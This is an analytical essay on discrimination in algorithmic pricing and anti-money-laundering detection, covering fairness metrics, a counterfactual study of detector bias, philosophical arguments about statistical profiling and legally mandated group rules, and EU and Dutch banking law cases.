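Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, measure demographic unfairness and proxy discrimination separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Demographic unfairness is the share of the variance in prices that differences between group averages account for. Proxy discrimination is the smallest squared distance between the actual prices and any set of prices free of proxying, divided by the variance of the actual prices. In the mileage example, deleting sex gives a demographic unfairness of 0.36 and a proxy discrimination of 0.14. The correction reduces proxy discrimination to 0 but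 leaves demographic unfairness at exactly 0.36.

Under this measure, a flat price counts as free of proxying, because a price that is the same for everybody cannot discriminate. The reversed example, where deletion made the gap too small, therefore also scores 0. An auditor who wants to know whether drivers pay the true cost of their mileage needs another test.

Lindholm and colleagues applied their measures to a real motor insurance portfolio with ethnicity as the protected attribute. They found substantial proxy discrimination against one ethnic group, and younger drivers in one group were more heavily affected. A portfolio-wide average can hide this difference, so they also calculated the effect for each policyholder.

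Regulators have simpler tests. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a draft Colorado regulation under which an insurer fits its model without the protected attribute, then adds the attribute and checks which coefficients change. In the example, the coefficient for high mileage falls from 320 to 200, which counts as evidence that mileage may contribute to unfair discrimination. Another test trains a second model to predict the attribute from the other factors. That model would be right 80% of the time in every row of the table above, so the test doesn't show whether the price depends on sex.

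According to Fagan, US law offers no clear threshold for any of these measures. Fagan proposes comparing decision tools and preferring the one with the weakest total proxy power. This works well when the tools are equally accurate. When the more accurate tool also relies more on proxies, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Fagan suggests that lawmakers develop caps over time.

In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) calculate how much accuracy would be lost by capping what price classes reveal about group membership. Charging every driver in the example their exact expected claims takes three classes: €600 for a group of only men, €200 for a group of only women, and €400 for a group with equal numbers of both. Hansen and colleagues prove that having one class for each level of risk, as here, reveals the least about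 group membership while still charging everyone exactly. If a cap requires the mix of men and women to be more similar across classes, some prices must therefore move away from expected claims. They also found that two sets of classes can reveal equally much about group membership yet differ greatly in how far prices must move to achieve the same result for each group. A lawmaker therefore couldn't determine from the cap alone how much accuracy would be lost.

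### Total, direct and indirect effects

Another way to measure an attribute's influence is to change it and follow the consequences. This requires a causal assumption, for instance that sex influences how far people drive. Mileage is then a mediator, a factor through which sex affects the price. Let Y(a, b) be the average prediction when everyone has attribute a but the mediator takes the values it would have under attribute b. For a change from b to a:

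- Total effect = Y(a, a) − Y(b, b)
- Direct effect = Y(a, b) − Y(b, b)
- Indirect effect = Y(a, a) − Y(a, b)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Take the original insurer before it deleted sex, when it charged everyone their expected claims. Men paid €560 on average and women €240, a total effect of €320. If women kept their own mileage but paid men's rates, they would pay 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 400 = €440. The direct effect of sex is therefore €200 and the indirect effect through mileage is €120. (These amounts match the earlier ones only because sex and high mileage each add €200.)

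After the insurer deletes sex from the model's inputs, the direct effect of sex is zero. Men then pay €496 on average and women €304, so the whole €192 difference is indirect. Under the corrected prices, the indirect effect is €120. The other €72 arose because the model used mileage as a proxy for sex, but splitting the difference into direct and indirect effects does not separate this €72 from the rest. An auditor who objects only to direct effects would approve both sets of prices.

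### An experiment with money-laundering detectors

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to software that flags suspicious payments. Banks keep transaction data secret, so the researchers used a synthetic IBM dataset of 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days, of which 5,177 (about 0.1%) were labeled as laundering.

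The dataset did not include countries, so the researchers inferred them from bank names or, failing that, from the currency each bank used most. They treated the sender's country as the protected attribute. The mediator was an activity score that combined the number and value of an account's transactions, and country explained about 9% of the variation in that score. The country names are only illustrative, because the simulation does not reproduce real laundering patterns.

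The study compared three detectors. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and scores each payment separately. GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA are graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points in a network and payments as the links between them. Each detector ran with and without the country and activity data.

The table shows how well the detectors worked and how the sender's country affected flagging. The F1 score combines the share of flagged payments that are laundering with the share of laundering that the detector finds; a perfect detector scores 1. The effects are percentage changes in the flagging rate for 21 countries, compared with the United States. Each is a median, so the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total.

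| Detector | F1 without → with added data | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 → 0.19 | +49% | −1% | +51% |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20 → 0.42 | −22% | −14% | −14% |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56 → 0.58 | −6% | +9% | −15% |

Effects varied widely between countries around these medians, especially for GNN-GIN. Changing the sender's country from the United States to Saudi Arabia raised the share of payments it flagged by 444%, from about 9 to about 51 in 10,000. The direct effect was +590%, and lower account activity offset part of it. In the simulated data, 0.45% of Saudi transactions were laundering, compared with 0.10% of American ones, so the detector had picked up a real difference in base rates. For France, the total effect was only +29% because an indirect effect of −141% offset most of the direct effect of +171%, so measuring only the total would have understated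 how heavily the detector relied on the country.

The effects are small in absolute terms because the detectors flag so few payments. With every sender set to the United States, XGBoost flags 0.248% of payments, GNN-GIN 0.093% and GNN-PNA 0.035%. (The paper prints these figures without a percent sign, but only percentages fit its other results.) This change of country altered the verdict on 0.15% of payments for XGBoost, 0.21% for GNN-GIN and 0.14% for GNN-PNA. For the graph networks, a few of the altered verdicts are an artefact of the method, which rescales the data and so changes some verdicts even on payments that already came from the United States.

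XGBoost's indirect effect is close to +50% for most countries, probably more because of the United States, the reference country, than because of the others. American accounts have an average activity score of 13.69, while the averages for the other countries in the results range from 9.42 to 11.36. Most of these effects might have been much smaller if Germany had been the reference country.

Multerer and colleagues conclude that the detector that gained most from the added data was also the least fair, and they present this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak because it comes from three detectors on one dataset. The researchers also added country and activity together, so the results don't show how much of GNN-GIN's improvement came from country. GNN-PNA, by far the most accurate detector, depended on country much less than GNN-GIN did.

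### When the law requires a direct effect

The study treats an indirect effect of country through account activity as potentially acceptable and a direct effect as unfair. But European law requires a direct effect for some countries. Article 18a of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive obliges banks to monitor business with listed high-risk countries more closely, including by increasing "the number and timing of controls". Banks must therefore treat two customers with identical account activity differently if only one deals with a listed country.

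Multerer and colleagues state that none of the countries in their data are on such lists. This is wrong for the EU, because their results include Russia, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2026) added to the list. The change took effect on 29 January 2026, according to Willkie's *EU Deems Russia a “High-Risk Third Country” for AML Purposes* (2026), and firms must now apply the stricter checks to any relevant transaction with a Russian connection.

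For Russia, GNN-PNA showed a direct effect of +3% and a total effect of −12%, which is a good result by the study's standard. But a European bank that relied on this detector alone would flag payments from Russia slightly less often than those from the United States and would break the law.

The bank could avoid this by separating the two tasks. A fixed rule could send payments involving listed countries for closer monitoring, while a detector without country data scored all payments. Country would then have no direct effect on the detector's scores, but it would still directly affect how the bank's whole system treats payments, as the law requires. Fairness tests have to cover the whole system, since a test of the detector alone would miss the rule.

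A direct effect in this statistical sense is not the same as direct discrimination. Multerer and colleagues treat the sender's country as protected, but in equal-treatment law it is usually only a proxy for a protected trait, so a bank may have an objective justification for using it even where no list requires it. A bank using GNN-GIN would need such a justification for the model's very large Saudi Arabia effect, since no list required it.

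The indirect path needs scrutiny too. Multerer and colleagues mention international students, who often have new accounts and receive money from abroad. Both are recognised warning signs, so a detector may often flag these students even if it never uses their nationality. Even if account behaviour counts as a legitimate mediator, that disadvantage may still be disproportionate.

An auditor could separate what the law requires from what the bank has added by measuring the effect of country twice, once with only the statutory rule and once with the whole system. Suppose that, among customers with the same account activity, the rule alone raises the number of checks from 9 to 30 per 10,000 payments and the whole system raises it to 51. The bank would have to justify the additional 21 checks itself. It would also have to explain why it chose 30, because Article 18a requires more checks but does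 not specify how many.

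## Whether accurate group predictions are unfair, and whether a legal duty changes that

A bank that has to defend its extra checks on payments to one country may be able to say that those payments involve money laundering more often than others do. If the figures are sound, critics have to explain what is wrong with acting on them. Philosophers have mostly debated this using the example of racial profiling, in which police officers consider race as well as behaviour when they decide whom to stop. But police forces usually choose to profile, so that debate is of little help in understanding what changes when a law orders someone to use a group average.

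The retirement age for airline pilots is a better test of that. From 1960, US regulations barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying for a major airline, and in 2007 Congress raised the limit to 65. This mandate is crude because, although pilots take regular medical examinations and simulator tests, a captain with perfect results has to stop flying for the airline at the same age as one who barely passes.

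Cost played a part in the rule's origin. *Age 60 Rule* (Wilkening, 2002) describes how Smith, the president of American Airlines, wanted three captains to leave and asked the pilots' union to join him in asking the regulator for a compulsory retirement age. The union refused. Smith also produced figures showing that the airline's younger pilots needed less training to move from propeller aircraft to jets, and so cost less. The figures may well have been accurate, but they could be used only to predict training costs, not the risk of a heart attack.

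### The argument from accuracy

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisations about people in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A simple argument for using them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision about a person should rest on the best evidence available.
2. Membership of a group with an unusual base rate is evidence about that person.
3. So the decision should take group membership into account.

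Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) illustrates such evidence with pit bulls, which made up 1% of American dogs but caused 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. The correlation is very strong, but if the country had 50 million dogs at the time (a round number for illustration), at least 499,980 of its 500,000 pit bulls killed nobody.

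Group membership can also stop being evidence once the decision-maker knows something else. In *Racial Profiling* (2004), a qualified defence of the practice, Risse and Zeckhauser imagine two isolated neighbourhoods. In one, 10% of residents are criminals, and in the other 50% are, regardless of group. Group X has 80 members in the safer neighbourhood and 20 in the other, while group Y has 20 in the safer one and 80 in the other. Overall, 18% of X and 42% of Y are criminals, but an officer who knows where someone lives learns nothing more from their group about whether they are a criminal.

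The first premise is weaker still, because institutions often give up good evidence for the sake of something else. Police would find a lot of stolen goods if they searched every house in a town, but the law forbids this. Lever (2007), the main critic of Risse and Zeckhauser, points out that suspects may remain silent and consult a lawyer even though these rights sometimes help the guilty escape. Accuracy is therefore a reason to use group membership, but other reasons may outweigh it. In a later chapter, *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race*, Lever accepts that generalising about people is usually unobjectionable, so a critic has to show what is wrong with a particular generalisation.

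The accuracy argument is also a poor defence of the pilot rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 pilots turn 60 and 10 of them will collapse at work in the next few years, compared with 2 of every 1,000 younger pilots. The rule removes all 10, along with 990 who would not have collapsed. A medical examination that fails 60 pilots, including 7 of the 10, leaves 940, of whom 3 will collapse, a rate not far above that of younger pilots. Someone who wanted the best evidence would use the examination, perhaps more often for older pilots, rather than age alone. *Age Discrimination in Retirement*, a law-journal note that went online in 2021, similarly argues that medical advances have made age an inadequate measure of competence and could supply a more reliable one.

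The rule's defenders must rely on other reasons. A date of birth costs nothing to check, and pilots cannot persuade a doctor to change it, as they might with a medical assessment. Pilots also know decades in advance when they will have to retire. Risse and Zeckhauser observe that profiling is less controversial when people can expect it and when the burden is small. Pilots can expect the retirement age, but it places a large burden on them.

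### Treating people as individuals

An employer passes over a well-qualified young woman because young women often leave their jobs to raise children or support a spouse. She has never considered doing so. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, a study of computational profiling, she objects, "Don't judge me by my group!" Her complaint is an argument with a widely shared first premise:

1. People are owed treatment as individuals.
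2. A decision-maker who relies on a group average does not treat the person as an individual.
3. So relying on a group average wrongs that person.

The problem is with the second premise, because evidence about an individual also relies on group averages. An irregular heart trace counts against a pilot only because other people with similar traces became ill. Liu and Liang (2020) give an everyday example in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*. Someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" infers that they are a couple from the generalisation that usually only couples talk like that. Schauer concludes that individualised analysis is itself an aggregate of stereotypes.

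The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen therefore defines individual treatment in a way that allows statistics. As Munch and Knudsen report in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, he holds that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual exactly when the decision draws on all the relevant evidence that is reasonably available, statistical or not. An airline that knew only its pilots' ages could meet this standard by using age. But the retirement rule makes an airline use age alone even when it has its pilots' medical results, so the airline cannot meet the standard.

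Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar, objects that this definition only requires decision-makers to be careful with evidence. A doctor who skips half of a patient's file also ignores available information, but the patient would complain that the doctor was careless, not that the doctor failed to treat them as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson agrees that the duty to treat people as individuals does not rule out generalisations, and he explains it as respect for their autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves how to live.

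Munch and Knudsen give the example of a fictional admissions officer, Parker, who discards an application because the applicant's name, Muhammad, suggests membership in a racial group with a higher crime rate. Parker judges Muhammad by the group's record, as if Muhammad had no choice about whether to commit a crime.

On this account, the nurse at the Dutch bank has a better complaint than the retired pilot. Whether she launders money depends on her choices, and her payslips and years of identical €300 payments are evidence of what she has chosen. The pilot does not choose whether to have a heart attack, although smoking and exercise affect the odds. Eidelson's objection therefore applies strongly to predictions of crime, overstaying or other deliberate conduct, and only weakly to predictions of illness.

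Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy fully explains the complaint. Wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without overlooking their individuality. Treating a person like a piece of furniture also ignores their autonomy, but without judging them by a group. They think decision-makers have to treat people as agents, which means considering each person's own beliefs, desires and intentions. A race or a sex has no intentions, so a decision-maker who judges someone's conduct by such a category alone has overlooked the person. On this view, a decision-maker may use the group average together with evidence about the person. The nurse's bank could consider the country along with her payment history, but should not stop her because of the country alone.

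### Predictions that rest on past injustice

Some predictions are accurate because of an earlier wrong. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) starts from a 1969 case about a company whose seniority system kept African Americans out of better-paid jobs. Segregation had denied them the chance to build seniority in those jobs, so a system that now looked neutral continued the exclusion. A federal appeals court prohibited the system but allowed whatever safety and efficiency required.

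The duty that Hellman derives from the case differs from a duty to compensate victims or to build fairer institutions. As Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, sets out the options, past injustice may also limit how people and institutions today deal with its victims. Applied to predictions, the argument runs:

1. If an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it.
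2. When injustice has raised a group's base rate, treating its members worse because of that rate compounds the injustice.
3. So there is a reason not to treat them worse, even if the prediction is accurate.

The conclusion is modest, since other reasons can outweigh this one. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes a stricter version for American courts, which would ask why sex predicts an outcome and presume its use unlawful if earlier injustice is the likely explanation. Hellman (2021) notes that injustice can also make the data wrong, in which case better data help with both problems. The Dutch bank's archive would be such a case, because it has a surplus of reports on the payments that analysts examined most.

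This argument does little to undermine the pilot rule, because hearts would weaken with age even in a just society. It is much harder to tell whether the argument applies to country risk. A state may supervise its banks poorly because of a colonial past, corrupt ministers or neglect, and a compliance department in Utrecht cannot be expected to find out which.

Risse and Zeckhauser challenge the second premise. They accept that discrimination partly explains higher crime rates among some minorities, but conclude that governments should remove the causes and that police may use the rates in the meantime. They argue that most of the harm of profiling is "expressive", meaning it arises mainly from other harmful practices that profiling brings to mind. Their example is a disorganised department store that takes 45 minutes to process a credit application. A white customer sees incompetence, while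 a black customer used to worse treatment elsewhere may see racism.

They support this with two thought experiments. They conjecture that nobody would resent the use of race in investigations in a society like the United States but without racism. They also suppose that a complete ban on profiling in the actual United States would leave resentment and distrust almost as high as before. They conclude that profiling itself adds only a small harm, which a reduction in crime could outweigh.

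Lever replies that profiling also feeds the racism that supposedly explains its harm. It probably discourages black people from living and working in white neighbourhoods, and it encourages everyone to picture criminals as black. Lever also rejects the claim that white people don't mind being profiled. They may not mind being classed as white, but the relevant question is whether they would mind belonging to a group that the police consider prone to crime.

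Neither side has measured the harm. Risse and Zeckhauser admit an "empirical gap", and Lever's claims are mostly about what is likely. Lever reports that Risse has since conceded that he and Zeckhauser may have underestimated the harm. But Risse and Zeckhauser's method also has a flaw that measurement would not fix. They suggest that the harms of racist practices overlap, so that removing one while the rest remain does little good. If ten practices together do great harm but ending any one helps only slightly, their method would justify keeping all ten, because it considers each one separately.

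Lever's other reply uses an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A hospital short of sterile gloves should give special consideration to patients with weak immune systems, because a minor infection could kill them. In the same way, Lever argues, a small additional harm matters more when it falls on people who already suffer unjustly. Profiling therefore has to meet a higher standard, though Lever allows that it could do so in exceptional cases. Hosein (2018) also argues that the answer depends on a group's history, so that profiling African Americans or Muslims is impermissible even if it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible.

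### Who pays for the mistakes

Even a good predictor is mostly wrong about rare events. If the Dutch bank's software did ten times better than the 0.5% in its archive, 380 of the 400 customers with roots in the listed country whom it stopped would still be honest. They pay for everyone's protection against laundering:

1. A profile makes innocent members of a group bear more of the cost of security than other innocent people bear.
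2. That is unfair unless they benefit on balance or receive compensation.
3. Profiled people usually get neither.
4. So profiling is usually unfair to its innocent targets.

Risse and Zeckhauser first question whether unequal burdens always need such a specific justification. People who live near an airport put up with noise for the sake of all travellers, and countries with conscription often draft only young men. Nobody can reasonably complain about such burdens in a society with what Risse and Zeckhauser call Functioning Reciprocity, which has five conditions. The public good must require unequal burdens, and people must widely recognise its importance. A democratic process must give proper weight to everybody's interests. The burden must stay within reasonable limits and respect widely acknowledged rights. Finally, people must accept that others carry different burdens for other public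 goods, and that this arrangement generally benefits society.

Where a society falls short of this, Risse and Zeckhauser accept the premise about benefit and compensation and try to show that profiling can satisfy it. Most crimes by African Americans have African American victims, so if profiling reduces crime, the group that bears the burden may gain overall. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover Arabs screened at airports, who get no special benefit from the screening, or Elmo Randolph, a black dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. Randolph gained nothing from those stops, and Risse and Zeckhauser would burden someone like him this way only when the need to fight crime is especially urgent.

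Lever doubts that the group gains much either. Police forces do not usually adopt profiling to benefit black neighbourhoods, and a force that cared about black victims would concentrate on protecting them. Random searches would share the burden more evenly. *Racial Profiling* (2014), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on Lever's first reply, argues that if a search is such a small thing, innocent white people should be willing to undergo one too. The challenge is fair, but random searches would catch fewer offenders per search. If 10% of a high-risk group and 5% of the population break a law, as in Risse and Zeckhauser's figures, police have to conduct twice as many random searches to catch the same number of offenders.

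The bank could compensate the 380 honest customers cheaply. Paying each of them €25 would cost €9,500 a month, or less than ten cents for each of its 100,000 customers. Risse and Zeckhauser suggest such payments for people whom the police screen but do not arrest, although they concede that some might find the payments insulting and that money cannot make up for abuse. The nurse might prefer that the bank keep her payslips on file rather than pay her.

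Age differs from race and origin because everybody who lives long enough passes through each stage. Risse and Zeckhauser mention young drivers, who pay high premiums now and benefit from lower ones later. A pilot who has to stop at 65 probably became a captain sooner because older captains had to stop too, so the losses and gains roughly balance over a career. Captains who were already close to 60 when the rule began lost more than they gained, because no such rule had forced out the captains before them. Someone who starts flying at 45 also loses more than they gain.

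### What the authority of a legislature adds

An airline's managers may conclude from all this that individual testing would be fairer. The law still orders them to retire their pilots, and one argument for obeying is that the decision was never theirs:

1. When people disagree about what is fair, a legislature that gives proper weight to everyone's interests may settle the question for all of them.
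2. Such a legislature has ordered airlines to retire pilots at a certain age.
3. So an airline should retire them at that age, even if it would have decided otherwise.

There are good reasons to accept the first premise. A legislature can collect evidence from every airline, and it saves no money when a captain leaves. Managers who followed their own view instead of the legislature's would give themselves more say than other citizens have. The 2007 age limit has a better claim to this authority than the original because Congress enacted it, whereas a regulator issued the original after hearing from an employer that stood to gain.

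This authority does not extend to unjust laws. In 1890 Louisiana ordered railway companies to seat black and white passengers separately, and staff who assigned a passenger to the wrong carriage could be fined or jailed. That duty was as explicit as the pilots' retirement age. But a legislature that passes such a law has not given proper weight to black passengers' interests, so the argument gives a railway no reason to obey it.

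The case is harder when a decent legislature makes a mistake. Laws could not settle disagreements if they bound only the people who agreed with them, so an airline has a reason to follow an age limit that is five years too low. That reason no longer applies when a law violates a basic right, and Risse and Zeckhauser set the same limit on unequal burdens. A law that requires seating people by race exceeds that limit, but one that ends a long career a few years early, on a date known in advance, probably does not.

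Foreign laws raise the question of whose interests the legislature considered. If a state forbade women to pilot any aircraft that lands at its airports, a Dutch airline would have to comply or stop flying there, but the state would have no authority over who pilots a flight from Amsterdam to Oslo. The same question arises when a domestic law burdens foreigners. An official who applies the ETIAS risk indicators can tell a European citizen that elected representatives approved the regulation that provides for the indicators. A Japanese tourist had no vote, and does not share in the other benefits and burdens that might make up for a delay. The official may still have a duty to apply the indicators, but needs a different argument to justify them to the tourist.

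Legislatures also pass equality law, which creates a further difficulty. If a legislature's authority is a reason to follow the retirement rule, it is equally a reason to follow the ban on age discrimination, so authority alone cannot decide between them. An institution that obeys only the law that requires accurate prediction is choosing which legislation to respect. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, notes that the US Supreme Court has "emphatically and repeatedly" refused to accept generalisations about groups as an excuse for otherwise illegal discrimination, but finds that practices which violate this principle are pervasive, including in medicine and the justice system.

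When laws conflict, a constitution outranks a statute, and a specific provision usually takes precedence over a general one of the same rank. A fixed retirement age for pilots therefore prevails over a general ban on age discrimination, but only for the people it covers. Western Air Lines also made its flight engineers retire at 60, although the federal rule applied only to pilots. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the airline had to show either that substantially all older engineers were unsafe or that it could not practicably assess them one by one. Other airlines employed flight engineers over 60 without any apparent loss of safety, and Western lost.

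### Applying the same rule to everyone

Another argument for obeying concerns how people apply a rule rather than who made it:

1. It is fair to treat everyone in the same position according to the same known rule.
2. If airlines made exceptions for pilots they considered fit, a pilot's career would depend on the employer and perhaps on connections.
3. So airlines should apply the age limit without exceptions.

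A thought experiment in Lever's later chapter supports the worry about exceptions. Suppose white people were much more likely than others to drive drunk, and stopping white drivers who leave a bar caught more offenders than the alternatives did. Lever would still reject the policy. Every white customer of a bar would face a possible stop, but the police could stop only a few, and their choice would probably reflect something irrelevant, such as an old car or a foreign number plate. A retirement age, by contrast, leaves no such choice to anybody. Risse and Zeckhauser also insist that a police force that profiles black drivers in white neighbourhoods must be just as ready to profile white drivers where the evidence points to them.

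A rule can be uniform and still sort people by the wrong trait, so the weak point is the phrase "in the same position". Apart from an exception for nurses attending children of the other race, Louisiana's law kept white passengers out of the black carriage just as it kept black passengers out of the white one. A rule may also be uniform only within one country. In November 2006 the international age limit for pilots rose to 65, while the American limit stayed at 60 until December 2007. For about a year, a 62-year-old foreign captain could land an airliner in New York and an American captain of the same age could not. Each country applied its rule consistently, yet the two pilots were in the same position in every respect that matters for safety.

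Equality law also applies uniformly. It requires decision-makers to disregard certain differences between people, so an appeal to equal treatment cannot show that age should count. This argument is a sound reason against private exceptions to a rule that is already acceptable on other grounds, but it doesn't help make the rule acceptable.

### Justified or only excused

People who say "the law made us do it" seldom specify whether they are offering a justification or an excuse. A justification would mean that they did the right thing, while an excuse would mean only that they don't deserve blame, even if what they did was wrong.

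Whether or not a law requires using an attribute, its accuracy can justify using it only if no better evidence is reasonably available. The legislature's authority can justify obeying a mandate that the decision-maker considers mistaken, but only if the legislature weighed the interests of the people affected, the law leaves their basic rights intact, and no higher-ranking equality law forbids what it orders. The pilots' age limit plausibly meets these conditions.

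The threat of punishment, however, can excuse obeying a bad law, but it does not make obeying right. A Louisiana conductor who risked jail for seating a passenger in a carriage reserved for another race had such an excuse, and its strength depended on what would have happened to him if he had refused to obey. The railway companies had more freedom to act, and one of them quietly cooperated with the activists whose challenge became *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the law. An institution that can both obey a bad law and help to contest it has a weaker excuse if it only obeys.

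A legal mandate does not excuse everyone subject to it. American Airlines could hardly claim that the regulator had forced it to retire its captains, since its president had asked for the rule. Western Air Lines could not use that excuse for its flight engineers, because no rule required it to dismiss them. Even a valid excuse protects only whoever obeyed the rule. A pilot who was fit to fly still has a complaint, which should be directed at the legislature.

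## Country risk and sanctions checks in banks

A bank that questions a payment because of its destination can cite legislation, as an airline can when it retires a captain at 65. But the pilots' rule sets an exact age, while much of banking law only requires banks to take a country into account. Banks decide a good deal of the rest, so a customer who objects to a check first has to find out whether the law required it or the bank chose it.

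Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to estimate risks and respond in proportion. Sanctions law forbids them to make any amount of money available to people and organisations on a sanctions list. Dutch complaints bodies have decided cases under both, and have settled the conflict with equal treatment in quite different ways.

### How a country gets onto the list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, evaluates how well countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing. It keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a "black list" of countries with more serious ones. The EU draws up its own list but follows the FATF closely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1184* (2025) added ten countries, including Kenya, Monaco and Venezuela, after the FATF had grey-listed them. It removed eight others, including Senegal and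 Panama.

The Commission's reasons for listing a country concern its government and supervisors. For example, Kenya still had to adopt a legal framework for firms that deal in virtual assets, and Monaco had to punish money laundering more severely. Criminals may well prefer countries with weak supervision, so a listing is relevant to risk. But the Commission did not derive it from a base rate, such as the share of €300 family transfers that turn out to be criminal. A bank that counted such cases might rank countries very differently.

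The lists also change often. DNB reported the FATF's latest update on 5 November 2026. After the EU changed its list in the summer of 2025, a customer who kept sending money to Dakar every month was no longer dealing with a high-risk country, but one who kept sending the same amount to Abidjan now was.

### What the bank then has to do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly to banks in every member state from July 2027. It lists seven stricter measures that a bank can take, such as asking for more information about the source of the money or the reasons for a payment, requiring a senior manager to approve the relationship, or checking the relationship more often. How much choice the bank has depends on who identified the risk.

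| Who identifies the risk | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| The Commission finds "significant strategic deficiencies" in a country | Apply the stricter measures, plus countermeasures that the Commission specifies |
| The Commission finds "compliance weaknesses" in a country | Apply the stricter measures that the Commission selects for that country |
| The bank finds a higher risk itself | Apply measures in proportion to the risk |

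The current directive requires the same measures for every country on a single list. The Commission has to use the FATF's grey list as its baseline for the "compliance weaknesses" category, so most countries on today's EU list will probably move there. A bank will then find it easier to show which checks the law required, and harder to blame the law for any others.

The European Union's *Annex III Higher risk factors* (2024) lists what to consider when a bank has to identify risks itself. The geographical factors include grey-listing by the FATF, corruption, sanctions, support for terrorism and financial secrecy. Living in a high-risk area is also a factor. Nationality appears only once, for people from outside the EU who seek residence rights in return for an investment. The annex is not exhaustive, so it does not stop a bank from adding nationality to its own risk factors, but the bank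 could not claim that the annex required it.

To identify a customer, banks normally have to record every nationality the person holds, as well as the place of birth. They usually don't have to give these attributes any weight in a risk score. Software developers can easily miss this distinction because a compulsory field looks like any other input.

If a bank cannot complete the required checks, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and record its reasons. A finding of high risk does not by itself trigger this duty. Banks have an incentive to treat the two cases alike, since an honest customer with a complicated file may cost more to investigate than the bank will ever earn from her.

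### Sending money to Senegal

In DNB's Senegal example, the destination of a payment could trigger extra checks but the customer's nationality alone could not. This settles the conflict between the legal duty to check and fairness norms by narrowing the grounds for extra checks.

DNB's narrower rule removes the direct discrimination but can leave most of the disadvantage in place for groups whose members send money to their families. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers are of Senegalese descent and that 600 of them send money to Senegal, as do 99 of the other 99,000 customers. If the bank selected customers by descent, it would check all 1,000. Under DNB's rule, it would not check the 400 who send nothing, but it would still check 60% of customers of Senegalese descent, compared with 0.1% of everyone else.

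The law requires banks to give these payments extra attention, so the argument has to be about how they do it. The new regulation requires banks to analyse each customer's own circumstances, which favours accepting payslips once from a customer like the nurse in the invented Dutch bank example, rather than asking for them every month.

When Senegal left the EU list, the automatic duty to apply stricter checks ended. A bank could still treat the country as risky on other grounds, such as corruption, but only on the basis of its own assessment. A bank that left the old country code in its software without making such an assessment was doing more than the law required.

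The regulation's wording may also undermine DNB's distinction. For countries with significant deficiencies, it requires stricter measures in dealings with "natural or legal persons from that third country". In everyday speech, a Senegalese citizen who has lived in Rotterdam for twenty years is "from" Senegal. Annex III points to a narrower reading, because it refers to customers resident in a risky area, and that reading also fits equal-treatment law better. But a cautious compliance department could adopt the wider reading, and a check triggered by a passport would then appear to be legally required.

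### A refused account and ties to Panama

In June 2020 a Panamanian woman with a valid Dutch residence permit asked Rabobank for payment accounts for herself and her children. She lived partly in the Netherlands and partly in Panama. According to the bank's notes, her Dutch husband had a transport company in Panama, she did its bookkeeping online, and she wanted to receive money from there to pay for groceries. Rabobank refused in July. She demanded the accounts and €3,000 in damages, arguing that she needed a Dutch account to take a job.

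Anyone lawfully resident in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, regardless of nationality. Under Dutch law, however, a bank must refuse the account if opening it would prevent the bank from complying with the Wwft. Rabobank argued that money from Panama would flow into the accounts and that the bank could not clearly see where that money came from.

Kifid ruled for the bank in April 2022, in three steps:

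1. Rabobank would have refused a customer of any nationality whose money might come from Panama, so it had not discriminated directly.
2. It might have discriminated indirectly, since such a rule could affect Panamanians in particular.
3. The ban on nationality discrimination does not cover distinctions that rest on generally binding rules, and the Wwft and the European risk factors are such rules.

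The third step is the exemption. Because of it, Kifid did not have to assess whether the refusal was proportionate, although Kifid acknowledged that the woman and her children had a weighty interest in taking part in society.

The exemption depends on the claim that the law required the refusal. The Wwft required stricter checks on someone with these ties, and refusal only if the bank could not complete them. Rabobank offered during the proceedings to investigate further. The woman attended one long interview but declined a second because she thought she had provided enough information, and Kifid held this against her. She also denied that she or her husband had a company in Panama, but did not explain why online registers named her as a director. The result is defensible on these facts, but it is weak authority for the broader idea that ties to a listed country are enough to refuse someone.

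The dates weaken it further, because the Commission's listing of Panama took effect on 1 October 2020, almost three months after the refusal. In July the bank was relying on the FATF's list and its own risk assessment, so the law required it to consider Panama but did not yet prescribe what it had to do as a result.

The exemption also covers only nationality. It does not apply to national origin, which Dutch law counts as part of "race". If the woman had complained about her origin, Rabobank might have had to justify any indirect disadvantage in full. Kifid considered only her nationality and her children's place of birth, and the equal-treatment act does not protect place of birth.

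A foreign government's rules do not have the same effect as binding European or Dutch law. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-81/24 that being on a US sanctions list does not alone bar someone from a basic account. A European bank with business in New York may still fear American penalties, but it needs more than the listing to refuse someone a basic account.

### ING and names that resemble a sanctions list

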